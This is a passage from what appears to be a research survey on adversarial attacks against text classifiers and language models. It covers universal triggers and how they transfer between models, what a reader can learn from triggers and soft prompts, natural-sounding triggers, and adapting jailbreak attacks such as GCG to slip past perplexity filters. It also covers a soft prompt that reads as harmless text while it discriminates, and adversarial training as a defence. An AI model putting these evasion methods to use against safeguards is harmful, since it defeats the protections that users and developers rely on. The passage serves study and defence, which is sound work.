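Transfer was weaker for question-answering models, where the trigger had to make the model give one exact answer. A trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model used to find it, but only 4.2% to 21.9% on three others. Wallace and colleagues then repeated the search using two copies of the source model, trained from different random starts. The new trigger succeeded less often on the source model (34.4%) but more often on the others (7.3% to 33.5%). Using two copies improved transfer for most question types, though not on every model.

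They found more direct evidence of overfitting by deleting tokens. Removing any one token weakened the triggers on the source model but could strengthen them on other models. A shortened trigger for "where" questions succeeded 51.3% of the time on the ELMo-based model, compared with 30.7% for the full version. They chose which tokens to delete by querying that model, so selection may explain part of the gain.

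Guo and colleagues tested whether edits made for individual texts transfer to other models. They ran GBDA on GPT-2 and tried the resulting samples on BERT and three other kinds of classifier, using only the classifiers' labels and at most 1,000 samples per text.

| Target | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | AG News | 94.7% | 7.5% | 84 |
| ALBERT | IMDB | 93.8% | 13.1% | 157 |
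| RoBERTa | AG News | 94.7% | 10.7% | 130 |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | 95.2% | 17.4% | 205 |
| XLNet | IMDB | 93.8% | 12.1% | 149 |

In every row, the average number of queries is slightly more than 1,000 times the share of texts that survived the attack. This suggests that the averages include failed attacks, which used all 1,000 samples. If so, the successful attacks needed only about 10 to 40 queries each. An attacker with a single attempt per text would still do worse than the table suggests, because the attack uses the target's answers to find a sample that works.

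Guo and colleagues also found that when they gave similarity to the original text less weight in the loss, the samples fooled other models more easily but changed the text more. Some of that gain may come from edits that also changed the correct label.

### Triggers found before the classifier exists

The attackers in these experiments had a model trained for the same task as the target model. Xu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could succeed using only the public language model that a developer starts from, without knowing the task.

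A gradient-guided beam search looked for triggers that, when inserted near a hidden word in a Wikipedia passage, made RoBERTa-large least likely to predict that word. The search used 512 passages per trigger and no labelled data. Many of the resulting triggers resembled leftovers from web pages, such as button labels and scraps of code.

Xu and colleagues then took the role of the developer and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large in two ways on six tasks, including film-review sentiment, news topics and fake-review detection. The first was prompt-based fine-tuning, which produces classifiers that fill a gap in a template. For this they used only 16 labelled texts per class on four tasks and 64 on the other two. The second was conventional fine-tuning, in which a classification head reads the output vector of a special token that represents the whole text.

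The table gives average success rates over the six tasks. An attack counts as successful if any of three triggers works. The last row covers prompt-based classifiers built from BERT-large, which Xu and colleagues attacked with the triggers they found on RoBERTa-large.

| Classifier | Random, 3 tokens | Searched, 3 tokens | Random, 5 tokens | Searched, 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, prompt-based | 12.4% | 36.0% | 17.7% | 49.9% |
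| RoBERTa, conventional | 4.8% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| BERT, prompt-based | not given | 38.7% | not given | 41.3% |

On prompt-based classifiers, the searched triggers were nearly three times as successful as random words. They transferred well to BERT, but the longer triggers lost most of their advantage, which again suggests that extra tokens can overfit the source model. The results varied widely between templates. On news topics, the average for five-token triggers was 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 38.3 points. The triggers were less effective against handwritten templates than against templates that contained only the gap, and training on more labelled texts made the classifiers more robust.

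The searched triggers did little better than random words on conventionally fine-tuned classifiers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how much each kind of training changes the model. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the original task of filling a gap, so a trigger that disturbs the vector at the gap before training usually still does so afterwards. Conventional fine-tuning drastically changes the vector that the classification head reads, so a trigger chosen for its effect on the old vector hardly moves the new one.

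This is plausible, but the two rows for RoBERTa don't test the same triggers. For the conventional classifiers, Xu and colleagues searched for triggers that changed the special token's vector as much as possible, whether or not this caused errors. Part of the difference could come from this less relevant goal. The result also doesn't mean conventional classifiers are safe from triggers in general. Howe and colleagues showed with GCG that an attacker who searches on the finished classifier can do much better.

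*PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) also attacks prompt-based classifiers, but it searches with labelled texts from the task and changes the developer's template. The method is close to AutoPrompt with the goal reversed, and it builds a five-token template from a shortlist of 100 tokens. RoBERTa-large was 33.02% accurate on film-review excerpts with the best template from a beam search, compared with 89.79% with AutoPrompt's template.

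A template that merely confused the model would leave accuracy near 50% on this balanced task, so the search must have reversed many correct answers. The evidence is weaker for IMDB and video game reviews, where the lowest accuracies were 43.23% and 42.00%. Those figures come from a version of the search that selects its final template by accuracy on the test texts, so they aren't a fair measure of performance on new inputs. Shi and colleagues built and tested each template on the same model, whereas Xu and colleagues' triggers had to keep working after both fine-tuning and a change of task.

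### Moving a soft prompt to another model

An attacker could try to translate a soft prompt from one embedding space into another. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models that work with both images and text: an image generator, an object detector and an image classifier. They tuned each vector for a helpful purpose, to serve as a new word for something to draw or recognise, such as a particular dog.

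They tuned 4,800 vectors, covering 40 concepts, and moved them between models with a linear map. To fit the map, they took more than 40,000 words that both models had in their vocabularies and chose the matrix $T$ that minimised the average squared error

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}(w) - T\,\mathbf{y}(w) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathbf{y}(w)$ and $\mathbf{x}(w)$ are the embeddings of word $w$ in the first and second model.

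The tuned vectors lost much of their performance when mapped to the second model. A bad map doesn't fully explain the loss, because the map worked well for ordinary words, and even those left out of the fitting performed almost as well as the second model's own embeddings. Random vectors close to ordinary words also worked after mapping, so matching no word doesn't explain the loss alone.

The tuned vectors reached their full performance on the original model even when Trabucco and colleagues kept each one no further from its starting word than half the distance to the nearest other word. Performance was the same whether or not the starting word was related to the concept. Trabucco and colleagues conclude that the vectors resemble adversarial perturbations more than new words, because they exploit details of one model. Moving the vectors to another model also changed the task, for example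 from drawing a dog to finding one, which could account for some of the loss in performance.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, tested helpful soft prompts on text classification. They compressed Llama 2 7B from 32 layers to two by training the small model to imitate the large one, then tuned a soft prompt on the small model. Copying the prompt directly to the large model made that model less accurate than it was with no prompt. They then refitted the copied prompt on public texts from another task, so that the large model's predictions, and the changes the prompt made to them, matched those of the small model.

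| Task | No prompt | Copied prompt | Refitted prompt | Prompt tuned on the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review excerpts | 78.67% | 55.28% | 90.02% | 94.84% |
| Tweets | 44.50% | 41.70% | 61.15% | 72.03% |
| Opinion phrases | 53.11% | 32.96% | 87.37% | 92.36% |

Refitting worked better when the two models had similar internal representations. When the small model had the same structure but had not been trained to imitate the large one, the refitted prompt reached only 85.38% on film-review excerpts and 45.65% on tweets.

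Refitting would help an attacker less than it helps a developer, because it requires gradients from the large model, and anyone who has those could tune an attack on that model directly. A copied prompt can still cause errors, as in the fall from 78.67% to 55.28%, but the attacker wouldn't control which ones.

Simpler conversions have also failed. *CoSPED* (2025) describes two attempts to move a soft prompt from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to a related 2.7-billion-parameter model with the same vocabulary but wider embeddings. Rescaling the vectors to the new width lost the information learned in tuning. Replacing each of the prompt's 100 vectors with its nearest token gave the first 100 entries in the vocabulary, in order, probably because tuning had started from those tokens' embeddings and hadn't moved any vector far enough to be closer to a different token.

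More recent methods train a separate component to make the conversion. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) uses a learned linear projection to pass soft prompts from the model that generates them to a second model. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) turns soft prompts into text, which any model can take as input. However, its translator is trained for one model's soft prompts, and another model would probably need its own translator.

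One recent result is more favourable to direct copying. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tuned one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text, detect objects. The same vectors, copied unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, raised its average detection score by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. Results in these experiments varied by 20% to 28% between random starts, so the gain is small compared with the noise. The two models also belong to the same family, so their embedding spaces may be more similar than those of unrelated models.

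## What can a person learn by reading an adversarial prompt?

People call an adversarial prompt "interpretable" when it consists of real words, when it reads like something a person would write, or when it helps a reader understand why the classifier makes a mistake. These are different properties. Every trigger consists of real tokens, but many don't read naturally, and a reader may not understand why a natural phrase works.

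*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found that putting "combined energy efficiency" in front of negative film reviews cuts a classifier's accuracy on them from 82.6% to 20.0%. The phrase is ordinary English, and a reader might guess that "efficiency" sounds like praise, but would be unlikely to predict such a large effect.

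| Prompt | Real words | Reads naturally | Helps explain the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody", before a sentence in an inference task | yes | no | yes |
| "zoning tapping fiennes" | yes | no | hardly |
| "combined energy efficiency" | yes | yes | hardly |
| A soft prompt | no | no | only with other tools |

### Words that mark a class in the data

The word "nobody" is informative because of how people made the data. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair and developed habits, such as using a negative word when writing a contradiction. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that these habits alone are enough to classify about two thirds of SNLI correctly, compared with one third by guessing among the three classes.

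That paper finds the telltale words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a class occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}.$$

*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) reports that 96% of the uses of "nobody" are in contradictions. About a third of all SNLI pairs are contradictions, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between "nobody" and the contradiction label is $\ln(0.96/(1/3)) \approx 1.06$. A word that is equally common in all three classes has a PMI of 0.

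Rare words can get a high PMI by chance, so researchers add 100 to every count before computing it. If a word occurs five times, always in contradictions, its counts for the three classes become 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI with contradiction drops from 1.10 to about 0.03.

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's second sentences this way and looked up the triggers their search found. "Nobody" had the highest PMI of any word for contradiction. All ten triggers that pushed the models towards contradiction were above the 97th percentile, including less obvious ones such as "cats", "sleeping" and "aliens". Eight of the ten triggers for neutral were above the 98th. The triggers for entailment matched the ranking much less closely, and "conspicuous" and "environments" were in the bottom third.

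Words with very high PMI for contradiction also work as triggers, without any gradient search. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.5% and 3.8%. The attack is therefore almost as strong when the attacker only counts words in the training data, which is good evidence that the models learned these associations from that data.

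But success against entailment pairs is weak evidence of bias by itself. Almost any new word can add something that the first sentence doesn't support. Song and colleagues tried 256 random three-word sequences, and the best one cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.8% to 0.4%. A typical random word does much less. Verma and Agarwal put random words from SNLI in front of the second sentences and compared them with triggers found on another model:

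| Correct class | No trigger | Random words | Searched triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

The neutral pairs are the most convincing evidence here, because random words hardly affect how the classifier labels them, while triggers that mark contradictions make it label most of them as contradictions.

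The bias also persists in newer models and data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trained a model on only the second sentences in SNLI, and the model's strongest cues for contradiction were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that a classifier can also do well from the second sentence alone when language models rather than crowd workers write the sentences.

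### Why contradictions are hard to flip

Triggers work much less well on contradictions than on entailment or neutral pairs. Wallace and colleagues suspect one reason is that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase this overlap, because the attacker chooses it without seeing the pair.

Verma and Agarwal instead point to words already in the sentence. The five words most strongly linked to each class occurred 312 times for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. On this view, a contradiction often contains a word strongly linked to its class, which outweighs whatever the attacker adds.

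The errors in their experiment suggest that each explanation covers a different part of the problem. With triggers, the share of contradictions that the model labelled as entailment fell from 1.3% to 0.6%, while the share labelled neutral rose from 7.6% to 15.8%. The overlap explanation fits the near absence of new entailment errors, but it doesn't explain why so few contradictions became neutral, since a sentence can be neutral without sharing words with another.

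Giveaway words could explain that, but only if enough contradictions contain them. Verma and Agarwal don't say how many sentences their counts cover, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* notes that even the strongest giveaway words are not very frequent. Comparing how often triggers succeed on contradictions with and without a giveaway word would test this directly, but neither team reports that comparison.

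A simpler possibility is that cues for neutral are weaker than cues for contradiction. In the 2026 study, the model that saw only second sentences had an average confidence of 0.84 for its contradiction cues, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment. A trigger that signals neutral would then have a weaker effect than one that signals contradiction, whatever the original sentence contains.

Verma and Agarwal also tested whether the weakness was easy to remove. They trained their model for one more pass on 6,000 pairs, half of which had triggers in front. Accuracy on attacked entailment pairs rose from 25.8% to 90.1%, and accuracy on ordinary pairs changed by less than two percentage points in every class. They conclude that the problem lay in the data, not the model's design. This is plausible, but the model may simply have learned to ignore an odd word at the start of a sentence.

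### When the words explain little

A person can learn much less from reading a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes". Song and colleagues note that its words occur 14 times on average in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 times for the words in ordinary reviews (a figure raised by common words like "the"). The classifier may have learned accidental associations from the few reviews that contain these words, or it may respond to their embeddings for reasons unrelated to the reviews, and a person can't tell which by reading the trigger.

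Word counts also explain only part of how triggers work on models that answer questions about a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each question type and the words next to the answers. "Because" had the highest PMI for "why" questions, and it appeared in their trigger for those questions. But one of their triggers for "who" questions contained "how", which never occurred just before the answer to a "who" question in the data.

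The best of 20 triggers built from high-PMI words was only slightly better than inserting the false answer alone. For "who" questions, it succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the answer alone and 34.4% for a trigger from the gradient search.

An experiment revealed more than reading the adversarial words had. Each question was cut down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and the attack was run again. It succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. The models evidently select text that fits the question type, and the rest of the question normally helps them avoid a false answer.

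*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) describes a case between these extremes, an attack on a classifier that detects unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. Eight frequent words that mark fair clauses in the training data, including "information", "payment" and "please", reduced accuracy on unfair clauses from about 80% to 60%. Eight-word triggers found by gradient search reduced it to between 13% and 23%, so word counts explain some, but not most, of the classifier's weakness.

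Many of the triggers found by search sound like courtroom procedure, such as "witness should testify" and "another opponent shall testify". A reader might guess that the classifier treats such language as a sign of fairness, perhaps because the underlying model, LEGAL-BERT, was trained on many legal documents. The researchers didn't test this hypothesis, but someone could do so by inserting other courtroom phrases that no search had chosen.

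### The words nearest to a soft prompt

A soft prompt has no words, so the obvious way to read one is to replace each vector with its nearest token. These tokens often don't work as an attack (see the earlier section on projection), but they could still roughly describe what the vectors do.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for a description of a soft prompt's vectors. It should be scrutable, meaning a person can make sense of it, and faithful, meaning it captures what the vectors do. One of the paper's tests of faithfulness is to give the model the tokens nearest to the vectors and check whether its performance stays the same.

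Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, argue that a scrutable text can be completely unfaithful. Let $p_d$ be a text of $L$ tokens and $p_c$ a soft prompt of $L$ vectors. Let $\text{proj}(p_c)$ be the text made of the nearest tokens, and let $\ell(p; D)$ be the average loss of a model $M$ on data $D$ with prompt $p$. Finally, let $p_c^*$ be the best soft prompt of that length on the training data. The hypothesis is that for every $L$, $M$ and $D$ there is a small $\Delta$ such that, for any text $p_d$ of length $L$, some soft prompt $\tilde{p}_c$ satisfies

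$$\big|\,\ell(\tilde{p}_c; D_{\text{test}}) - \ell(p_c^*; D_{\text{test}})\,\big| < \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \text{proj}(\tilde{p}_c) = p_d.$$

In other words, whatever text someone chooses, there is a nearly optimal soft prompt that reads as exactly that text.

To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty for distance from the chosen text's embeddings:

$$\min_{p_c}\ \ell(p_c; D) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p_c - \mathbf{e}(p_d) \rVert_2^2}{L}.$$

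Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary soft prompt tuning, while a very large $\gamma$ keeps the vectors very close to the embeddings of the chosen text. Most experiments used $\gamma = 0.01$, and each search began at those embeddings.

They tuned helpful prompts for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on five classification tasks. The 62 target texts were unrelated to these tasks: 32 were instructions for other tasks, and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. The table gives averages over all the texts and three random seeds. Overlap is an F1 score, which is 100% when the nearest tokens contain exactly the words of the target text.

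| Task | Accuracy, free soft prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to a text | Overlap with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

With one prompt, a model classified news at 89.2% accuracy, while the tokens nearest to the prompt formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, which read as a line of computer code, a model sorted film reviews into five classes at 50.5% accuracy.

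Tying the prompt to a text lowered accuracy by about 1.5% relative to a free prompt, whether the text correctly described the task or was irrelevant. Matching an arbitrary text was easier with larger models. On two-class film reviews, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

The results support the hypothesis for prompts of moderate length, but not for every length $L$. With four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60% when the prompt kept its accuracy. The hypothesis also doesn't define what counts as a "small" $\Delta$, so it's hard to say what result would refute it.

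Nearest tokens that don't match the target text can also contain a clue about the task. In the five-class film-review prompt, the target's "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is the name of one of the classes. But a reader who didn't know the target text couldn't separate this clue from the other tokens.

### Why one text fits many vectors

Infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token, although each token has only one embedding. Let $\delta$ be the distance from token $i$'s embedding, $\mathbf{e}(i)$, to the closest other embedding. By the triangle inequality, any vector less than $\delta/2$ from $\mathbf{e}(i)$ is more than $\delta/2$ from every other embedding, so its nearest token is $i$. Khashabi and colleagues prove that the same many-to-one relation holds for nearly all ways of projecting vectors onto tokens.

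In the two-coordinate example, the vectors $(0.4, 2)$ and $(-0.1, 2)$ both read as $p$, but the loss is 0.4 at the first and −2.1, the lowest possible value, at the second. Someone who sees only $p$ therefore can't tell whether the prompt is useless or the best possible one.

This argument shows that many vectors correspond to the same text, but not that those vectors can have very different effects. Khashabi and colleagues argue that they can because the model is deep. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every later layer can amplify a small difference between two vectors. The vectors that Trabucco and colleagues tuned for image models are good evidence for this, since they reached full performance without moving more than half the distance to the next word.

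The prompts in these experiments were helpful, but an attacker could choose a harmless sentence and tune an adversarial soft prompt to read as that sentence. Khashabi and colleagues describe a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications and shows customers its harmless nearest-word reading, although the prompt discriminates against a minority group.

A reader can't tell what a soft prompt does, or that it is safe, from the words nearest to its vectors. Those words indicate roughly where the vectors are, which may reflect the search's starting point more than the task. If someone runs the nearest tokens through the classifier and they have the same effect as the vectors, the words are at least a working trigger, but the reader still has to explain why it works.

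### Asking a model to describe a soft prompt

More recent methods use the model's own processing of the vectors. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced InSPEcT, which works as follows:

1. Run the language model on the soft prompt and save the vectors at one of its layers.
2. Write a second prompt with several examples of task descriptions, followed by placeholder tokens.
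3. Run the model on the second prompt, and at a chosen layer replace the placeholders' vectors with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text, which should now describe the soft prompt's task.

On tasks such as sentiment and news classification, the best descriptions of soft prompts named every class. Descriptions improved as the soft prompt became more accurate, and longer prompts were easier to describe.

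Ramati and colleagues also looked for the SNLI bias. They tuned ten soft prompts of 14 vectors on SNLI, saved them at several points in training, and examined which features the prompt used for each label. Words already known to be misleading cues in SNLI appeared more often once training began, while common words and random words appeared slightly less often.

They then measured whether the model's predictions followed those cues. For example, if 65% of the pairs containing "outside" are entailments but the model labels 70% of them that way, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive for words that appeared in a description and centred on zero for words that didn't. A test gave a $p$-value of about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, but this probably overstates the certainty, because many measurements came from the same ten prompts at different stages of training.

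This is the closest a soft prompt has come to the kind of lesson that "nobody" provides. But the evidence is a correlation, because Ramati and colleagues didn't change a description, convert it back into vectors and check whether the predictions changed.

*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* trains a model to write the descriptions. The researchers generated 5,500 small classification datasets, tuned a soft prompt of 20 vectors on each, and trained a copy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B to turn the vectors into the list of class names. This translator named 80% of the classes in datasets not used in its training. InSPEcT named none, even after the researchers searched for the best pair of layers.

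A second translator, trained on more varied tasks, writes full instructions. To test whether they were faithful, the researchers gave the instructions to the original model in place of the soft prompt. The outputs scored 0.22 for overlap with the correct answers, about 32% of the soft prompt's 0.70. About 84% of the instructions did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. The researchers used labelled examples to pick the best of ten translations for each task, so a single translation would probably do worse.

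Some translations were fluent but wrong. For the prompt that sorts film reviews into five classes, the translator described a task of labelling posts as invitations, retweets or information, and a reader without the original data would have no reason to doubt this description.

The researchers also point out that their translator learned what each task is but not how the soft prompt solves it, because its training examples contained only task descriptions. This seriously limits its use on adversarial prompts, where the reader already knows the attacker's goal, such as getting every review classified as negative, and wants to know which weakness the vectors exploit.

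*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* shows why such methods need a control. The study tuned soft prompts for object detection on an image-and-text model, then prompted the model to describe them. When prompted directly, the model usually output the nearest token, which was the blank space that tuning had started from. In a longer procedure, the model wrote and summarised descriptions with the soft prompt active. This produced a text prompt that scored an average of 12.5 on a 100-point detection scale. The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the text's value came from the procedure. The gain was larger on some images, such as 4.1 points on aerial photographs.

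### What natural wording costs the attacker

A natural trigger may not explain much, but it can be harder for a person or a filter to notice. Researchers often measure naturalness by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, their perplexity is 100, the same as if each had been drawn from 100 equally likely tokens.

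Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. Patel and colleagues searched for five-token prompts to help a small language model classify film reviews, with and without a penalty on perplexity. The penalty lowered accuracy from 81% to 71% and changed the sample prompt from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". When they optimised perplexity alone, a 15-token prompt consisted mostly of the word "Info", because a repeated word is easy to predict, and accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

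Song and colleagues searched only among texts that a generator could produce. Their generator turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. The search adjusts that vector by gradient descent to raise the classifier's loss, but keeps it within a fixed distance of its starting point so that the generator keeps producing plausible text. They ran the search from 256 starting points and chose the trigger with the best balance between low classifier accuracy and low GPT-2 loss (the logarithm of perplexity).

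The table compares their natural triggers with the unrestricted ones from Wallace and colleagues' search on the same classifiers. Each cell gives accuracy with the natural trigger, then with the unrestricted one, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Texts | No trigger | 3 words | 5 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0% | 43.0% / 18.9% | 25.9% / 10.7% | 27.0% / 15.5% |
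| Negative reviews | 82.6% | 20.0% / 9.1% | 17.1% / 5.3% | 8.6% / 2.9% |
| Entailment | 89.8% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Neutral | 86.5% | 2.5% / 0.1% | 2.3% / 0.0% | 3.3% / 0.0% |
| Contradiction | 79.8% | 54.6% / 47.2% | 40.1% / 13.4% | 26.8% / 23.0% |

On film reviews, natural wording weakened the attack by 6 to 24 percentage points. A longer trigger can sometimes make up for this. On negative reviews, eight natural words did slightly better than three unrestricted ones. Part of the gap may come from the vocabulary. Both searches excluded a list of sentiment words, but the unrestricted triggers still included "soggy", "vividly" and "riveting", which are close to opinions about a film.

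Most of the loss in attack strength seems to come from using the generator, rather than from choosing its more fluent outputs. When Song and colleagues ignored GPT-2 loss in the final choice, the eight-word triggers lowered accuracy by less than one additional percentage point, while their perplexity rose by a factor of seven to nine. Among the 256 candidates for negative reviews, the correlation between GPT-2 loss and accuracy after the attack was only −0.08, so the more fluent triggers were about as strong as the others.

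Natural wording barely weakened the triggers on entailment and neutral pairs, but those results are less impressive because the triggers may have changed the correct answer. Two of them were "he was jailed" and "a man stabbed his son". If the first sentence doesn't mention a jail, a second sentence that begins "he was jailed" no longer follows from it, so the model is arguably right to change its answer. A meaningless trigger avoids this problem, but triggers become more likely to change the text's meaning as they make more sense.

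### Can people spot the triggers?

Crowd workers in a study by Song and colleagues found natural triggers more natural than unrestricted ones, but still far from ordinary writing. Comparing the triggers alone, they chose the natural one as more natural 77.8% of the time and the unrestricted one 10.9% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. When the triggers were placed in front of real texts, the shares were 61.2% and 21.7%. When workers judged each text on its own, they rated 44.3% of the natural attack texts as natural, compared with 22.8% of the unrestricted ones and 83.1% of real texts.

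In the unfair-clause study, Xu and colleagues tried a much less demanding restriction, barring pieces of words and special symbols from the search. Across nine combinations of trigger length and position, this weakened the attack by between 1 and 6 percentage points. For example, an unrestricted eight-token trigger at the start of a clause left accuracy at 12.8%, and one made of whole words left it at 13.9%.

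Nineteen people then tried to find the altered sentence among four. They found unrestricted triggers with 21% higher accuracy on average, and 19% faster, than the other kind. Fragments that looked like spelling mistakes stood out most in legal text. The participants were personal contacts of the researchers and knew to look for changes, so an ordinary reader who isn't expecting an attack might notice fewer triggers of either kind.

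Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, added two restrictions to Wallace and colleagues' search. The trigger had to follow a common part-of-speech pattern, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and the search tried to maximize the classifier's loss minus a small multiple of GPT-2 perplexity. The search kept the best five partial triggers at each step, because the strongest single word may not fit into any grammatical phrase.

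| Reviews attacked | No trigger | Unrestricted | With both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 91.0% | 8.6% | 4% |
| Negative | 89.3% | 9.3% | 12.1% |

The restricted triggers were stronger on positive reviews, so the unrestricted search probably missed better triggers. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate how much natural wording weakens a trigger.

The success rates also don't compare with Song and colleagues' results. The restricted triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality". Both are grammatical, and it's easy to see why they work, but like "useless endurance useless" they may change the correct label. Even random search found "pointless sooooo lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews to 11.3%. The attack mostly confirms that a sentiment classifier responds to strong sentiment words.

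Template classifiers also have triggers that read naturally. *LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) used a gradient-guided beam search and required the trigger's tokens to fit together. It found universal triggers that still worked after developers had fine-tuned the model.

### Perplexity as a filter

An attacker who knows that a defender filters inputs by perplexity can search for triggers that pass. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko and colleagues measured how much such a filter weakens attacks on chat models. They replaced the neural language model with counts of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of a token given the one before it is

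$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

where $C$ counts occurrences. They added 1 to the count of each pair so that a new pair wouldn't have a probability of zero. The filter computes perplexity over every run of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, and rejects the input if any run exceeds 38,276. They chose this threshold to let 99.9% of natural text through.

The filter tolerates some strange wording. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1/100 and a pair that never occurs in the data has a probability of one in a billion. A run with two such unseen pairs has a perplexity of

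$$\big((10^{9})^2 \times (10^{2})^5\big)^{1/7} = 10^{4},$$

so it passes. With three, the perplexity is $10^5$, and the filter rejects the text.

The perplexity filter stopped the strongest attacks in their original form, but the researchers adapted them by allowing only token swaps that pass it. Averaged over ten chat models, the success rate of GCG fell from 28% without the filter to 24% for the adapted version, and that of the strongest attack, a random search, fell from 89% to 82%. At least on these models, the filter therefore only slightly hinders attackers who plan for it. Passing it is much easier than sounding natural to a person, so this small loss doesn't contradict the larger losses on film reviews.

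Counting pairs also shows someone reading an attack exactly which pairs are unusual and which kinds of text they come from, whereas a neural language model gives a single score for how surprising the text is. The researchers found that effective attacks often used pairs that were absent from the data or typical of sources such as Reddit and computer code. Finding out why the model responds to the text still requires experiments on the model, as it did for "nobody".

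## Does training against continuous attacks protect against token attacks?

In adversarial training, a developer trains a classifier on attacked texts with their correct labels so that it learns to resist attacks. Because the classifier's weights change at every step, an attack that worked earlier may no longer reveal a weakness. The developer has to keep generating new attacks, so the computation each search takes matters far more than it does to someone attacking a finished classifier.

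Under the earlier compute model, an ordinary training step on a text of $n$ tokens takes about $6Nn$ FLOPs. Ten rounds of GCG with 128 candidates per round take about $2{,}600Nn$ FLOPs, more than 400 times as many. Eight gradient steps on the text's embeddings take about $32Nn$ FLOPs, roughly five times as many as the training step.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compared the training time of two methods on a chat model with 7 billion parameters. One weight update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG triggers, and 3.2 seconds with the paper's own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT). R2D2's batches were four times as large, so it took about 120 times as long per text.

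Embedding attacks therefore take little enough compute to run at every training step. But the perturbed vectors generally match no token, so a classifier trained on them may not resist a spammer who can only type words.

### One training step

The developer looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(y, f_\theta(\mathbf{e}(x))\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(y, f_\theta(\mathbf{e}(x)+\boldsymbol{\delta})\big)\Big].$$

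Here $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ is the change to the embedding of token $i$, $\epsilon$ limits its length, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacked texts count. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. One step with perturbed embeddings runs as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of a batch of reviews, and start with no perturbation or a small random one.
2. Run the classifier forward and backward to get the gradient of the correct label's loss with respect to $\boldsymbol{\delta}$.
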